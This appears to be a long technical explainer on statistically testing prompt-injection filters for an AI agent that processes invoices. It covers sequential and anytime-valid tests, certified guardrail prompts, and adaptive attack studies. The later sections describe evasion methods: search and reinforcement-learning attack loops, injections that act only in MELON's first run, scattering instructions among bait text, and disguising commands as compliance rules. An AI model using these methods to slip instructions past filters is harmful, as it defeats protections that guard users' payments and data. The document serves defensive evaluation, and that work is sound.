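With more injections, the firm can set a higher threshold. With only 299, it has to set the threshold by the single hardest injection, so one labelling error could make the filter delete far too much. Lewis and colleagues found a similar problem in document review. In one of their test categories, the most expensive of 100 simulated reviews cost 14 times as much with 14 sampled documents as with 30, because the smaller sample forced the review to continue well past its target.

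### A stopping rule from literature screening

Researchers who summarise the scientific literature often screen thousands of abstracts, with software putting the most promising first. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes a rule for when they can stop. At some point the researchers leave the software's order and read the remaining abstracts in random order. After each one, they calculate how likely they would be to find so few relevant abstracts if recall, the share of all relevant abstracts found, were still below the target. They stop when this probability drops below 5%.

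Suppose the researchers have screened 5,000 of 20,000 abstracts, found 190 relevant ones and want a recall of 95%. They would be below the target if at least 11 relevant abstracts remained among the other 15,000. With 11 remaining, a random sample of about 3,600 would miss them all 5% of the time. So the researchers can stop if they read about 3,600 randomly chosen abstracts and find no relevant ones. If they find one, they have to read about 5,100 in total.

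Callaghan and Müller-Hansen check the rule after every abstract, which does no harm in the example. If exactly 11 relevant abstracts remain, finding the first brings recall to 95%, so the rule can stop too early only while the sample contains none. They simulated a million samples in each of six situations. In the situations where recall was below the target when sampling began, the rule stopped too early in close to 5% of samples.

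A filter's test doesn't have this safeguard. When a reviewer finds an injection that the filter let through, the filter's recall stays the same. A firm that copied the rule and checked after every document would accept bad filters too often.

Evidence from literature screening suggests that informal stopping rules are risky. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of abstracts. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule reliably reached its recall target, and it often stopped later than necessary. (Müller-Hansen also co-authored the simulation study.) Most of the other methods could stop too early when the software found nothing new for a while. A tester who plants injections one kind at a time will see similar stretches in which the filter misses nothing, so the firm should put the injections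 in random order. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found that 57 of 96 published reviews that left abstracts unread didn't report their stopping rule.

### Deciding after every injection

Abraham Wald and others developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War, according to the textbook *Sequential Statistics*. With this test, the tester decides after every item whether to accept, reject or continue. The firm has to specify an acceptable miss rate, an unacceptable one, and how often it is willing to be wrong about each.

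Suppose it chooses 0.5% and 2%, with errors of 5% both ways. After every injection it calculates how much more probable the results so far would be with the bad filter than with the good one:

Λ = (0.98 / 0.995)^catches × (0.02 / 0.005)^misses

Each catch multiplies Λ by about 0.985, and each miss multiplies it by 4. The firm accepts the filter when Λ falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and rejects it when Λ reaches 19. If the filter misses nothing, the firm accepts it after 194 injections. Each miss adds about 91 to the number of catches needed for acceptance.

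| Misses so far | Accept after this many catches | Reject if the latest miss came within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 286 | – |
| 2 | 377 | – |
| 3 | 468 | 82 injections |
| 4 | 559 | 175 injections |

A fixed test with the same two target error rates takes 523 injections and allows up to five misses. Wald's test needs about 340 injections on average for a filter that misses 0.5% of them and about 250 for one that misses 2%. His limits are approximations, and in this example the true error rates are about 3% for rejecting the good filter and 5.1% for accepting the bad one.

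The test gives little assurance about filters whose miss rates fall between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. A filter that misses 1% of injected instructions would pass about 63% of the time, so a firm that insists on 99% recall has to set the unacceptable rate at 1%. If it sets the acceptable rate at 0.25%, it can accept a filter after 391 straight catches, and each miss means about 184 more catches are needed.

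An individual test can also run very long if the filter's miss rate lies between the two rates. The firm should set a maximum length beforehand and reject any filter that reaches it without a decision. This can only lower the chance of accepting a bad filter, though it also rejects a few more good ones.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test lets a firm make a decision after every injection, but only by the rule chosen at the start. The firm may want to stop for reasons it can't foresee, such as a budget cut or a deadline. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models with fewer labels, warns that ordinary confidence intervals can become invalid when testers keep updating them and use them to decide when to stop. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving a new bound after every trial, with a 95% probability that all the bounds are correct at once.

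*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the underlying idea as a bet. Suppose a sceptic says the filter misses at least 1% of injections. The firm starts with $1 and bets against this claim at odds that would be fair if the filter missed exactly 1%. If the sceptic is right, the firm can't expect to make money, and its chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. The firm can therefore reject the claim as soon as it has $20.

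If the firm stakes all its money on each catch, every catch multiplies that money by 1/0.99. It reaches $20 after 299 catches, but a single miss leaves the firm with nothing. This is the zero-miss plan in another form. A more cautious bet, designed for a filter that misses 0.2%, multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99 after a catch and by 0.2 after a miss, so the firm can continue after a miss.

| Misses | Injections needed, size fixed in advance | Injections needed, stopping at any time |
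|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

Checking the results after every trial therefore requires about a quarter more injections, but the firm doesn't have to choose a row of the table beforehand.

To get a full confidence sequence, the firm places such a bet against every possible miss rate, and the bound excludes the rates it has won against. The number of tests needed depends on how the firm spreads its stakes. If it spreads them evenly over all miss rates from 0 to 100%, it needs 984 straight catches to bring the bound below 1%, because most of the stake is on rates far higher than any plausible filter's.

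A firm that needs only a few looks can divide the 5% among them instead. With five planned looks at 1% each, it can accept at the first look after 459 catches without a miss. Bax and Shtoff (2024) point out, for comparisons of two versions of a product, that making it easier to stop early requires stricter requirements later.

These methods still need independent injections, so a firm that plants several variants of one template should bet only once per template.

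### When no injection turns up, or too many get through

Suppose a firm tests its filter on 50,000 random documents from real traffic, and neither the filter nor the reviewers who read them find an injection. The firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.006% of documents in that traffic contain an injection the reviewers would recognise. But the firm has learned nothing about the filter's recall, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The test should end with no verdict rather than a pass.

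Reading more pages is unlikely to help. Khodayari and colleagues found 8 injections per million pages on the web. At that rate, the firm would have to read about 370,000 pages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It should therefore set a reading limit in advance and switch to planted injections when it reaches that limit.

The firm could settle for a claim about the number of misses, such as "fewer than 50 in the million documents that the filter passed". To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to check a random sample of about 58,000 documents and find them all clean. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that cleverer sampling can't do much better. To rule out m misses among N passed documents, any valid audit has to check on the order of N/m of them, here 20,000, even if it adapts as it goes and can label every document the filter flagged. This limit applies to audits that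 can use only the labels, so to check fewer documents the firm would have to make further assumptions about where the misses are.

A test with planted injections can stop early if the filter is doing badly. The plan with 628 injections allows up to two misses, so the firm can stop at the third because the filter has already failed. A filter with 95% recall reaches its third miss after 60 injections on average. If the third miss comes on the 60th injection, the firm shouldn't report a miss rate of 3/60, or 5%, because that calculation overstates the rate on average when a test ends on a miss. The unbiased estimate subtracts one from both numbers, giving 2/59, or 3.4%.

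The firm can also stop when a pass is still possible but unlikely. Suppose it chose the plan that uses 1,940 injections and allows up to 12 misses, and the filter misses nine of the first 500. Even a filter with 99.5% recall would have only a 7% chance of missing three or fewer of the remaining 1,440. Stopping early to reject a filter never makes the firm more likely to accept a bad one, so the firm can do it at any time.

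A tester who suspects that the filter is bad can look for its weak points and still get a valid result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a betting method that lets testers choose what to test next based on earlier results. Suppose the vendor claims that the filter misses at most 1% of every kind of injection, and the firm bets against this with odds designed for a miss rate of 5%. The firm can reject the claim if the filter misses three of the first 47 injections, even if the firm switched to injections with false refund claims as soon as one of those got through. The same freedom would be misleading in a test meant to show that the filter is good, because a tester could choose the kinds of injection that are easy to catch.

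### Repairing the filter and testing it again

Suppose the filter misses 6 of 299 injections. The vendor studies the six, adds a rule for each, and runs the test again, and the filter removes all 299. If the new rules recognise only those six texts, the filter was certain to pass the second test but still misses about 2% of other injections. The vendor has again tested until the result looked good, this time by changing the filter and reusing the same injections.

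The repaired filter needs fresh injections, and the firm also has to account for the number of attempts. One way is to give each attempt half the allowed chance of error of the one before, starting with 2.5%. If the filter misses none, the first attempt then takes 368 injections, the second 437 and the third 505, and each further attempt adds about 69. The firm can continue indefinitely, and the chance that it ever accepts a version that misses 1% or more of injections stays below 5%.

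New injections take a lot of work to produce, so testing several versions of a filter on the same set would be useful. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to do this when the detector is an ordinary language model whose system prompt tells it to answer "block" or "allow". The aim is to find the prompt that lets through the most harmless text while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

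The first method, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts using only training data. It then tests each one on a separate certification set and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound. Because any of the 20 could look good by luck, CPS gives each a twentieth of the total allowed error probability (a Bonferroni correction). It keeps the prompts whose bound is below the limit and picks the one that lets through the largest amount of harmless text. If none qualifies, it returns nothing.

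Choosing among 20 candidates only about doubles the number of catches each one needs. With a total error of 5%, each candidate needs 597 catches without a miss to show 99% recall, compared with 299 for a single filter. But the candidates have to be finished before the firm looks at any certification results.

The second method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts in response to those results. It protects the certification set with a procedure called Guess-and-Check:

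1. For each new prompt, it calculates a bound on the miss rate from the training data. If this guess is already above the limit, the prompt fails and the certification set remains untouched.
2. Otherwise it calculates a second bound from the certification set. If the guess was the more pessimistic of the two, the search receives only the guess and learns nothing more than that the check succeeded.
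3. If the guess was too optimistic, the search receives a rounded figure based on the certification set, and the procedure records a failure.

Each answer reveals little, so the number of possible answer histories stays manageable, and the procedure divides the permitted error among them. Every check and every failure makes later bounds stricter. The search must stop when the procedure can no longer give a valid rounded answer.

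Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on four collections, two of prompt injections and two of leaked information, with a total error of 10%. This table shows results for BIPIA, a collection of documents with and without planted injections, measured on a part that neither method had used.

| Judge model | Limit on missed attacks | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless text allowed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless text allowed |
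|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none found | none found | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | none found | none found | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Across both injection collections, CPS found no acceptable prompt in 4 of 12 settings, while CRISP always found one. But with GPT-4o mini and a limit of 10%, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless documents, compared with 16% for CPS.

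To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues re-split BIPIA 50 times and ran CRISP on each split with miss-rate limits of 20% and 30%. CRISP found a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and no prompt's miss rate exceeded its limit on the test data. The miss rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the method is more cautious than necessary.

All these limits are much looser than the 1% an invoice firm might want. The smaller injection collection has only 149 attacks for certification, so even if a prompt caught them all, CPS could not certify a miss rate below about 3.5%. With the 903 attacks from BIPIA, CPS could certify a 1% miss rate only if the prompt missed at most one attack.

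Both methods also assume that future attacks come from the same distribution as the certification set. Jawad and colleagues say that the guarantee can become invalid if the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model changes, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. They split each collection at random, so the certification and test attacks came from the same distribution and the experiments couldn't test this assumption. They removed exact duplicates first, but close variants of one attack could still end up in both sets.

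## How is the filter tested against an attacker who adapts?

In all the tests so far, the firm chose its injections before running the filter. An attacker can instead plant an injection, see whether it works, and change it if it doesn't.

Suppose the invoice firm's filter misses 1% of injections, and an attacker sends 100 invoices with unrelated wordings. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked, and the filter may miss nearly everything this attacker sends afterward, even though its recall on the firm's test set is still 99%.

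A static test set is a list of attacks that the tester fixes beforehand and doesn't change in response to the filter. It measures an average. If m(x) is the probability that the filter misses injection x, the test estimates the average of m over all the injections its writers might have put on the list, using

(1/n) Σ m(x_i)

for the n injections that are on it. An attacker wants the largest m(x) they can find. Two filters with the same average can have very different maximums. One might miss every injection 1% of the time at random, while the other always misses one kind in a hundred and catches the rest.

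Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers on language models have overlooked an old lesson from image recognition. Variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke newly published defences there, so a convincing test had to include attacks designed against the defence in question. Many papers on prompt injection instead use fixed lists of attacks that worked on older models, and others run an attack program without adapting it to the defence. The 389 attacks in SPILLWAY's tests were in effect a static test set too, because a program had tuned them against a different defence.

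### The attack loop

According to Nasr and colleagues, most adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate injections.
2. Score: the attacker runs them against the defended agent and measures how close each came to working.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update: the attacker uses the results to change how the next candidates are written, and starts again.

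One complete run of this loop from a fresh start is a campaign. It ends in success or failure, however many attempts it contains.

The second step is the hardest to get right. If the only feedback is whether the attack succeeded, the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt and has to search at random, which makes the filter look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate language model read the agent's output and grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

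A score can also mislead the attacker. In one experiment, the attacking program learned to repeat a phrase because this raised its score, although the repetition was little evidence of how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change in the text would change the output. With black-box access and scores, the attacker can submit any text and sees the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. With black-box access and no scores, the attacker sees only the final output.

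A system with a filter contains at least two models, so the tester has to state how much access the attacker has to each. For example, Wang and colleagues have published DataFilter's model, so an attacker can have white-box access to the filter even if the agent model is closed and commercial. The attacker can test injections on a private copy for as long as they like, and the firm will see none of these attempts before the finished injection arrives.

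An attacker may also know how the defence works. MELON, one of the defences in the study, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as coming from an injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent model, an attacker who knew nothing about this design succeeded in 76% of scenarios. An attacker who knew the design soon found injections that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded in 95%.

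### Four families of attack

Gradient attacks use white-box access to work out which words to replace. The best-known method, GCG, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a passage of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks unreliable for language models because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They used a gradient attack against only one defence.

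In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model that receives a reward for each attempt and is trained to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Nasr and colleagues gave it five attempts per session and 32 sessions per target. Against DataSentinel, a detector that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text, the attacker's rewards stayed low at first. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and its rewards rose steeply, so a test that stopped early would have made the defence look strong.

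Search attacks improve the examples given to the attacking model without changing the model itself. A program keeps a varied pool of past attempts, shows the model some of them with their scores, and asks it for improved versions. This needs no access to any model's internals. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

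The fourth family is human attackers. They are slow and expensive, and their skill varies widely, but they can think of approaches that a program wouldn't try. Search and human attackers are the most practical choices for an acceptance test, because both work on any filter the firm can run.

### Getting past an edit

To beat a context filter, an attacker has to write an injection that survives the filter's edits in a form the agent model will obey. The attacker chooses the document x, but the agent model reads F(u, x), where F is the filter and u is the user's request. A detector only classifies the document, so if the attacker gets it classified as harmless, the agent model reads it exactly as written.

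These two aims can conflict. Geng and colleagues built this conflict into PISanitizer, which deletes whatever most strongly influences a model that has been told to obey everything. Geng and colleagues had a gradient program look for a way around it by minimising

ℓ₁ + β · ℓ₂

where ℓ₁ falls as the agent model becomes more likely to obey, ℓ₂ is the average attention score the filter gives to the injected instruction, and β balances the two. They report that the two terms can pull the program in different directions. The resulting attacks worked 62% of the time without the filter and never with it.

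The filter's edits can also help an attacker. For instance, an attacker can scatter the pieces of an instruction among bait text, so that the filter joins them when it deletes the bait. An attacker who can see the filtered text also learns much more than they would from a detector's score, because they can see which words the filter removed and change only those.

If a filter is itself a language model, an injection can give it instructions, as Das and colleagues showed with GPT-4. An injection can also fool such a filter without instructing it, by making the malicious passage look like part of the user's task. CommandSans can't follow instructions, but it can still mislabel a well-disguised command.

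An attacker who changes an injected instruction to get it past the filter may make it too weak to affect the agent. Three of the adaptive attacks that Geng and colleagues wrote by hand succeeded only 35–40% of the time without the filter, compared with 66% for a standard attack on the same documents. With the filter, they succeeded 0–3% of the time. If the attacks that succeeded with the filter would also have succeeded without it, then for the most successful of the three, the filter missed about 3 of every 35 attacks that would have worked, or 9%, rather than 3 in 100. The tester therefore has to run every attack with the filter off as well.

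### Twelve defences, and 500 people trying to break them

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Three add warnings or reminders to the prompt, three train the model to resist, four are detectors, and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates close to zero. The adaptive attacks defeated all 12, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

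Of the defenses in the study, the four detectors are the most similar to a context filter. The attacker received each detector's confidence score and verdict. The table shows the results on AgentDojo scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent model. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard template, and the median number of queries covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Detector | Attack success, static | Attack success, search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed, no attack |
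|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

In the static test, PIGuard appears to stop every attack and Protect AI half of them. Under the search attack, PIGuard stops fewer than a third and Protect AI stops a tenth. But the agent completes only about half as many tasks with PIGuard as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such a detector would keep its advantage once tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

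The static test is even less informative when the agent model is GPT-5 Mini. The standard template never worked on that model, so the attack success rate was 0% with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios both with no defence and with PromptGuard, so a firm that ran only the static test would have wrongly concluded that PromptGuard was flawless.

The human part of the study was a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. They beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

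That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the program had one run without a restart. Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot between runs, so the program would probably have done better with several. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

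The share of individual submissions that succeeded was often tiny, such as 0.4% with MELON in front of one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A firm could report this as 99.6% protection, even though somebody had beaten the defence. These rates also can't be used to compare defences, because different people submitted different numbers of attempts, and the contest rewarded anyone who had found a working text for submitting shorter versions of it. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32.5% of submissions succeeded with the Protect AI detector and 12.8% without it, although the detector probably didn't help the attackers.

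Other groups have reached similar conclusions with their own attackers. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and finds no existing defence that both withstands it and leaves the agent useful. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives an example in which DataSentinel fails 100% of the time once the attacker adapts.

### The same filters under both kinds of test

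On three static benchmarks, attacks against an agent protected by DataFilter succeeded 2.2% of the time on average, even counting only the most successful attack on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues then wrote attacks that address the filter directly, for example by asking it to pass the injected instruction along as clean data. These succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 16–78% without the filter.

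Those attacks were adaptive only in that their writers knew about the filter. Wang and colleagues wrote several texts and, on one benchmark, assigned them to test cases at random. Nobody changed a text after seeing it fail, so the result is closer to that of another static test set.

Wang and colleagues also report that when the search program from *The Attacker Moves Second* ran the whole loop, it succeeded in 83% of scenarios with DataFilter, 93% with PromptArmor and 100% with no defence. They acknowledge that their filter, DataFilter, cannot stop this kind of attack. Some of the successful injections they examined were disguised as a necessary step of the user's task. These exploited the assumption behind DataFilter that an injection is extraneous to the task.

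The 83% isn't directly comparable with the 2.2%, because the agent model seems to have changed as well. The static tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, while the other figures in the search experiment match those Nasr and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the filter must have failed in at least 83% of the campaigns, whichever agent model was used, because an attack can succeed only if the filter lets a working injection through.

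The results also don't establish that DataFilter is better than PromptArmor. If the experiment used the same 80 scenarios as the original study, the difference is about 66 successful campaigns versus 74. With one run per scenario and a lot of variation between runs, that difference could easily be luck.

With GPT-4o, CommandSans reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 34.67% to 5.80%. Das and colleagues also tested the filter against expert human attackers instead of a program. The attackers could place one email in an agent's inbox and tried to make the agent forward a summary or send a message of their choice. They had the source code but not the trained model's parameters. The interface showed them which passages the filter had removed, and they could switch the filter off to check that an attack worked without it.

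Of about 360 submissions, 2.82% succeeded. That is lower than the static result, but it is the rate for single submissions, not whole campaigns. An attacker who sent 25 emails, each with an independent 2.82% chance of success, would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attackers learn from each attempt. The successful ones found two methods, breaking up words with punctuation so that the filter didn't recognise them and disguising instructions as compliance rules, as mentioned earlier.

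Das and colleagues then retrained the filter, partly on deliberately garbled text, and report an attack success rate of 1.69% for the new version. They retrained it after the contest, so nobody had a chance to adapt to the new filter. Only the first version's 2.82% is therefore evidence of how a filter copes with attackers who respond to it. The lower rate shows only that the new version copes better with attacks designed for the first.

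PISanitizer has the best results. Six static attacks, tested on six document collections, succeeded 0–4% of the time. Six adaptive attacks, four written by hand and two optimised by a gradient program, also succeeded 0–4% of the time, compared with 35–82% without the filter. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the dilemma they designed into the filter. The gradient program's difficulties are consistent with that explanation, but also with the simpler one that gradient attacks on language models often fail. The main tests did not use search programs, reinforcement learning or human attackers.

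These experiments also used the same small Llama model in the filter and as the agent model. This is the hardest case for an attacker, because the filter is likely to detect any text that the agent follows. If the firm uses the small model to filter input for a much larger agent model, an attacker can look for text that only the larger model can interpret and follow.

| Filter | Static attacks | Attacks written or optimised by the filter's builders | People with feedback | Search program |
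|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 2.2% | 0–1% | – | 83% |
| PromptArmor | 5.9% | – | – | 93% |
| CommandSans | 5.8% | – | 2.8% of submissions | – |
| PISanitizer | 0–4% | 0–4% | – | – |

A dash marks a test that none of these three studies ran. The two filters with a figure in the last column look the worst, but they are also the only two that were tested against a search program. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer looked perfect on AgentDojo until an attacker adapted to it, which suggests that a dash shouldn't be read as a zero.

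Static test results can also fail to hold up even when the attacker doesn't adapt. When Geng and colleagues ran DataFilter on documents of several thousand words, a standard attack succeeded 0–30% of the time, depending on the document collection.

### Are such attackers realistic?

Wang and colleagues call the search attack an "unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario". The attacker in that experiment knew the system and its defences and could try hundreds of texts. Someone who plants an injection on a web page usually doesn't know which agent will read it, and may never learn whether it worked. A firm might also notice hundreds of failed attacks. The Common Crawl study found that most injections on the web today are simple commands. On this view, a filter that stops 98% of ordinary attacks is worth having, and a test that every filter fails doesn't help a firm choose one.

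Nasr and colleagues reply that security engineers have long assumed the attacker knows how the system works, because designs leak and a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. They also chose not to set a tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence doesn't work if an attacker can break it with a day's work on ordinary rented hardware.

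When the search broke one of the four detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only 21 to 46 attempts. An attacker who can email a company's assistant and wait for a reply could make that many attempts in a few days. If the filter is public, the attacker can make the attempts on their own copy, although they still have to guess which agent model the company uses. They need only one success, because they can reuse or sell an attack that works.

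But the critics are right that testing only whether a defence can be broken doesn't measure how much harder it makes an attack. A filter that raises the number of attempts needed from 13 to 1,000 may be good enough for an agent that sorts newsletters. Reporting the attacker's success rate at several query budgets would show this difference. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which tests agent models rather than filters, the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an attacker for hundreds of rounds against models that had secrets to protect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer, so a test that stopped at ten rounds would have ranked it far above the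 others.

The firm should therefore choose the attacker according to what the agent can do. If the agent makes payments, the firm should assume an attacker who knows the filter and has time to practise. If it only summarises public web pages, a smaller attack budget is reasonable, as long as the firm states it with the result. The static test is still worth running first, because it takes little effort and a filter that fails it needs no further testing.

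### A protocol for the adaptive test

The invoice firm should write down every choice about its adaptive test before the first campaign and run the whole test on simulated accounts.

1. **Scenarios.** The firm picks a set of invoices and a harmful goal for each, such as a payment to the wrong account. It confirms that each goal is achievable by letting the attacker try with the filter off. A scenario in which the attacker fails even then can't show anything about the filter.

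2. **Access.** The attackers receive a full description of the filter and a copy they can query. If the filter's parameters are public, or are likely to become public while the firm uses it, the attackers receive those too. The firm states separately what they know about the agent model.

3. **Feedback.** After each attempt, the attackers see the filtered text, any score the filter calculates, and what the agent did. This is more than most real attackers would see, but it makes up for the short time the testers have. If the firm also wants to know how the filter performs against less informed attackers, it can run separate campaigns in which they see only the agent's actions.

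4. **Budget.** The firm fixes the number of queries per campaign, the number of fresh starts per scenario and the hours each human tester will spend. A limit of 800 queries with several fresh starts would go further than the search in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which had only one start. The firm records the attempt at which each campaign first succeeds, so that it can report the results for smaller budgets as well.

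5. **Attackers.** At least one is a search program that uses a strong language model, and at least one is a group of people who didn't build the filter. The firm adds reinforcement learning if it can afford it. A gradient attack is an optional extra and shouldn't be the only automated one.

6. **A check on the attackers.** The same attackers also attack a filter that others have already broken, such as one of the detectors above. If they fail, the firm needs better attackers. Their quality varies widely: in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, an existing public attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and the paper's own attacker in 6 of the same 80 with just 25 queries. The paper also notes that few earlier adaptive attacks can be reproduced, so the firm should keep its attack program and settings for later tests.

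7. **Confirming a success.** The firm runs each winning injection several more times with the filter on, because both models may respond differently from run to run. It then runs the same text with the filter off. A campaign counts against the filter if the operative part survives and the injection works without the filter. A person reads every winning text to rule out tricks that exploit only the scoring.

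8. **Counting.** The firm counts campaigns, never single attempts. If an attacker fails 799 times and then succeeds, the filter has lost one campaign out of one, and its score isn't 99.9%. Several campaigns on one scenario form a cluster, like variants of a template.

9. **Settings.** The filter runs with the same threshold and model that the firm will use in practice, and the firm measures false removals at those settings. Otherwise the vendor could submit a very strict version for the attack and a milder one for the clean invoices.

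10. **Repairs.** A repaired filter needs new campaigns, just as it needs fresh injections in a static test. Replaying the old winning texts is a useful check that the repair works, but it doesn't count as an adaptive test.

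## What does it prove when the attackers fail?

Suppose the invoice firm runs 20 adaptive campaigns of 800 attempts each, and none of the 16,000 attempts succeeds. If the firm treated every attempt as an independent trial, the rule of three would put the success rate per attempt below 3/16,000, or about 0.02%.

But the attempts within a campaign aren't independent, because 800 variations on one bad idea can all fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore treats the whole campaign as one trial, and thinks evaluators are most likely to exaggerate their evidence by counting attempts separately.

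The firm therefore has 20 trials. At 95% confidence, the success rate of such a campaign is below

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. That number only describes the attacker the bound covers, who makes 800 attempts per campaign. The bound doesn't apply to longer campaigns.

| Independent campaigns, all failed | Upper bound on a campaign's success rate |
|---|---|
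| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A 14% success rate would be bad, because if ten real attackers each ran one such campaign, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78%.

The campaigns also have to be independent, so each one must start with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the others. If four teams run five campaigns each and reuse their own ideas, the firm may have little more than four independent trials, and four failures give a bound of only 53%.

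### Fifteen thousand attacks without a leak

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the April 2026 study of models with secrets to protect, the most successful defence was an output filter that blocks any answer containing text from the model's confidential instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

The attacking program sent ten messages a round for 500 rounds, or 5,000 per campaign. It ran three campaigns against the output filter alone and three against the filter combined with all the other defences. Six campaigns make 30,000 attacks, so the figure of 15,000 may be for each set-up. Three failed campaigns give an upper bound of 63% on a campaign's chance of success, and six give 39%.

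The scoring weakens the result further. In the study, an answer counts as a leak if it contains one of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The filter checks for the same kind of match, so it blocks nearly everything the scoring would count. According to the paper, both the filter and the scoring would miss a secret that the model encodes or spells out letter by letter. The scoring also did little to steer the attacking program toward such answers, because the program used the same score to choose which attacks to develop, and the score never rose above zero against this filter.

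The figure therefore supports only the narrow claim that the filter reliably blocks exact copies of known text. That is useful for a chatbot that holds a password, but it is not evidence about a context filter, which edits text before the agent reads it. A list of secrets is short, whereas an injection can be phrased in a practically unlimited number of ways, according to the paper. The invoice firm also needs to prevent payments triggered by injections, and such a payment may leave no trace in the agent's answer.

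The defence in the study most like a context filter was a screen on the user's messages that used fixed patterns and a language model. It broke in round 39, sooner than any other defence. The comparison is indirect because all the attacks came from the user and none from a document. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

### Would the same attackers have broken a weak filter?

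A campaign can fail because the filter is good or because the attackers are not. Kaur's argument about discrimination separates the two explanations. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign breaks a weak filter, and q₀ the probability that it breaks a good one. The formula for a clean result on a fixed test set then carries over, with campaigns in place of prompts. After n independent failed campaigns, the odds that the filter is weak change by

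Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

and the evidence from each failed campaign, in bits, is

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

Each bit of evidence in a filter's favor halves the odds that it is weak. If the attackers break 90% of weak filters and 10% of good ones, one failed campaign provides log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, so the odds fall ninefold. If weak filters fail on 0.1% of prompts and good ones on 0.05%, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

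The table compares several procedures that Kaur uses as illustrations. The rates are invented and don't describe any real attackers.

| Procedure | Failed trials | Breaks weak systems | Breaks good systems | Evidence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 |
| Campaign | 1 | 90% | 10% | 3.17 |
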